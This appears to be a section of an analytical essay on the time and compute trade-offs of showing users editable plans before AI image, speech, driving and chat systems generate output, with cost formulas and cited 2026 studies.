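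The number of attempts a user should expect to make depends on how often edits work. Liu and colleagues moved boxes in ATLAS layouts to positions right beside the old ones and redrew the pictures. The object landed in its new box about 90% of the time, so if each retry had the same chance, a move would take 1.1 attempts on average. This estimate is probably optimistic, because they tested only objects that ATLAS had already drawn correctly in their original boxes.

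The formula also includes the planning time only once, which is correct if the user drags a box and the renderer redraws the picture without running the planner again. If every edit goes through a planner that repairs the rest of the file, as in BBQ's Refine mode, the planning time is added for each attempt, and the two planned attempts take 76 seconds instead of 68.

A more serious weakness is that both formulas use the same $u$, although a plan gives the user more to read. In the example with six direct attempts, planning is faster as long as the user spends less than 66 seconds on each of the two planned attempts. If direct generation needed only three attempts, that limit would fall to 21 seconds.

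The extra stage also takes computing power, which a direct generator could use to draw several pictures at once and let the user pick one. A planned picture that beats one direct picture might not beat the best of four. *Agentic Visual Generation* argues that comparisons between such systems should match their budgets. According to its documentation, Reve sells a similar option for some calls, in which the model puts more effort into a picture for more credits without making the request slower.

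### Reusing a finished stage

Separate stages let software avoid repeating work. In the interface Reve opened to developers in July 2026, one call creates a layout without drawing anything, another draws a picture from a layout, and a third extracts a layout from an existing picture. A program can rerun only the step that changed, draw many pictures from one layout, or apply one edit to many pictures. Reve describes these calls as experimental and gives no timings.

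Suppose a charity wants the park poster for 50 towns, each with its own title. Using the numbers above, planning and drawing every poster separately would take 1,400 seconds of computing. Planning one layout, changing the title in each copy with ordinary software, and drawing all 50 would take 1,008 seconds.

Sharing one layout across a batch of any size can't save more than the planner's share of the work, $p/(p+r)$, which is 29% here and about 12% for ATLAS's smaller model. The designer's saving is larger. If checking a layout takes ten seconds, checking one instead of 50 saves more than eight minutes. But a mistake in the shared layout would appear on all 50 posters, so it makes sense to draw one poster before the rest.

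Saving time may not save money. GMI Cloud, which resells access to Reve's model, found in July 2026 that all-in-one calls to create a picture, edit one or combine several each cost a flat 150 credits, so a small edit costs as much as a new picture.

Reuse is most useful when the final rendering is fast. *DesignAsCode* (2026) presents a system that produces graphic designs as web pages. The system takes one to five minutes to plan a design, collect or generate its images, write the code and check the result, which is slow for a first draft. But a browser can redraw a web page almost instantly, so moving a headline afterwards doesn't require running the planner or an image model again.

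### The work of reading a plan

A user reading at a typical 240 words a minute would need over four minutes to read one of FIBO's 1,000-word captions, longer than all six direct attempts take in the example. Hardly anyone will read a plan that long in full, so the interface has to help users find the few lines that matter.

Learning the fields also takes time, but only at the start. Someone who spends ten minutes learning a tool that saves 112 seconds per picture, as in the example with six direct attempts, recovers that time by the sixth picture. If the tool only reduces two attempts to one, it saves 22 seconds per picture, and recovering the ten minutes takes 28 pictures. An editor with many fields can therefore be worth learning for a designer who uses it every day, but not for someone who makes one birthday card a year.

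In a study of simulated errands, He and colleagues found that involving people in the planning significantly affected the mental demand, time pressure and frustration they reported. The researchers had expected the study to take 30 minutes, but people who both edited plans and checked actions took longer and were paid for an extra ten minutes. Their errands ended correctly only slightly more often than those of people who did neither.

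### Everything, only the doubtful parts, or nothing until asked

A system that shows the whole plan lets a careful user catch any recorded mistake, but the reading time grows with every field. Showing only the doubtful decisions is quicker. Suppose it takes $a$ seconds to answer a question, and there is a probability $q$ that the planner's default is wrong and will cost another attempt. Asking saves time on average if

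$$q\,(u+r) > a$$

With five seconds per question and 30 per attempt, the planner should ask only if its default has more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong. With ATLAS's larger model, an attempt takes about 154 seconds, and a 3% chance is enough. With a renderer that takes two seconds, the chance has to exceed 42%. Slow, expensive outputs therefore justify many more questions than quick ones. (If one new attempt can correct several wrong defaults together, each question is worth less than this.)

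When a user has no view on a decision, as with the engineer's colours in reComposer's user study, any default is acceptable, so asking wastes time. Li and colleagues considered making people answer every question, but decided that this would force them to choose before they were ready and stop them from benefiting from the model's suggestions. One participant still valued the questions for "not wasting time and tokens generating an image" before settling what it should contain.

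This approach depends on the planner's estimate of its own uncertainty, so a planner that is confident about a bad default won't ask about it. Also listing assumptions, as reComposer does, reduces this risk.

The remaining option is to generate the image immediately and keep the plan available on request. Reve's ordinary image-creation call allows this because it returns the layout with the finished image. Users who like the image never have to open the layout. But the first image may anchor users before they see the plan.

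People also differ in what they want to see first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) includes interviews with 12 people who used a writing assistant that produced both a plan and a draft. Four started with the plan, five concentrated on the draft, and three went back to the plan only when they needed it. When a picture takes a few seconds to generate, showing the plan on request is probably the best default, because a wrong first attempt wastes little time. When it takes minutes, asking the user a few questions beforehand is a better use of time.

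ATLAS compromises by displaying its reasoning while it works. Users can interrupt before the drawing starts if they see it misreading the request, and they lose no extra time if they don't look.

### Live voice, games and chat

People in conversation usually leave about 200 milliseconds between turns, too little time to read one line of a plan. *Harness TTS* (2026) shows that a planner can work at this speed. Its planner writes a ranked list of audio tools for producing expressive speech. A four-billion-parameter model took a median of 180 milliseconds to write the full list, or 980 if it reasoned in writing first. Speech can start once the first item is ready, which took 34 milliseconds without the reasoning. But if the user had to approve the list first, the pause would last seconds however fast the planner was.

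Users of live systems can still edit settings that affect only later output. A listener could change "cheerful" to "calm" while the voice is speaking and hear the difference in the next sentence. Similarly, the robot's fast control loop in HiMe keeps running while the planner spends several seconds on a new plan.

A live system can also explain a decision after acting on it. *GridDriver* (2026) describes driving software that plans a car's path in 32.7 milliseconds and takes an average of 153 milliseconds to write a one-sentence explanation. To avoid delaying the next plan, it spreads the writing over later sensor readings and finishes each sentence about a fifth of a second after the plan it explains. By then, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has moved almost three metres, so the passenger can inspect the decision but cannot change it.

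Games allow even less time. At 60 frames per second, each frame lasts under 17 milliseconds, so nobody can approve a layout for each one. Studios have to make their edits in advance, as they can with DLSS 5's masks and settings for individual objects. A player could still edit something that changes more slowly, such as a companion character's goals, while the game continues.

Text chat allows longer pauses, but the answers are often so short that a plan would take as long to read as the reply. Someone who asks for a two-sentence thank-you note can read it and ask for a warmer one in less time than it takes to correct an outline. A plan is more useful when the user asks for a 20-page report, because a wrong assumption could waste several minutes of the chatbot's writing time and much more of the user's reading time.
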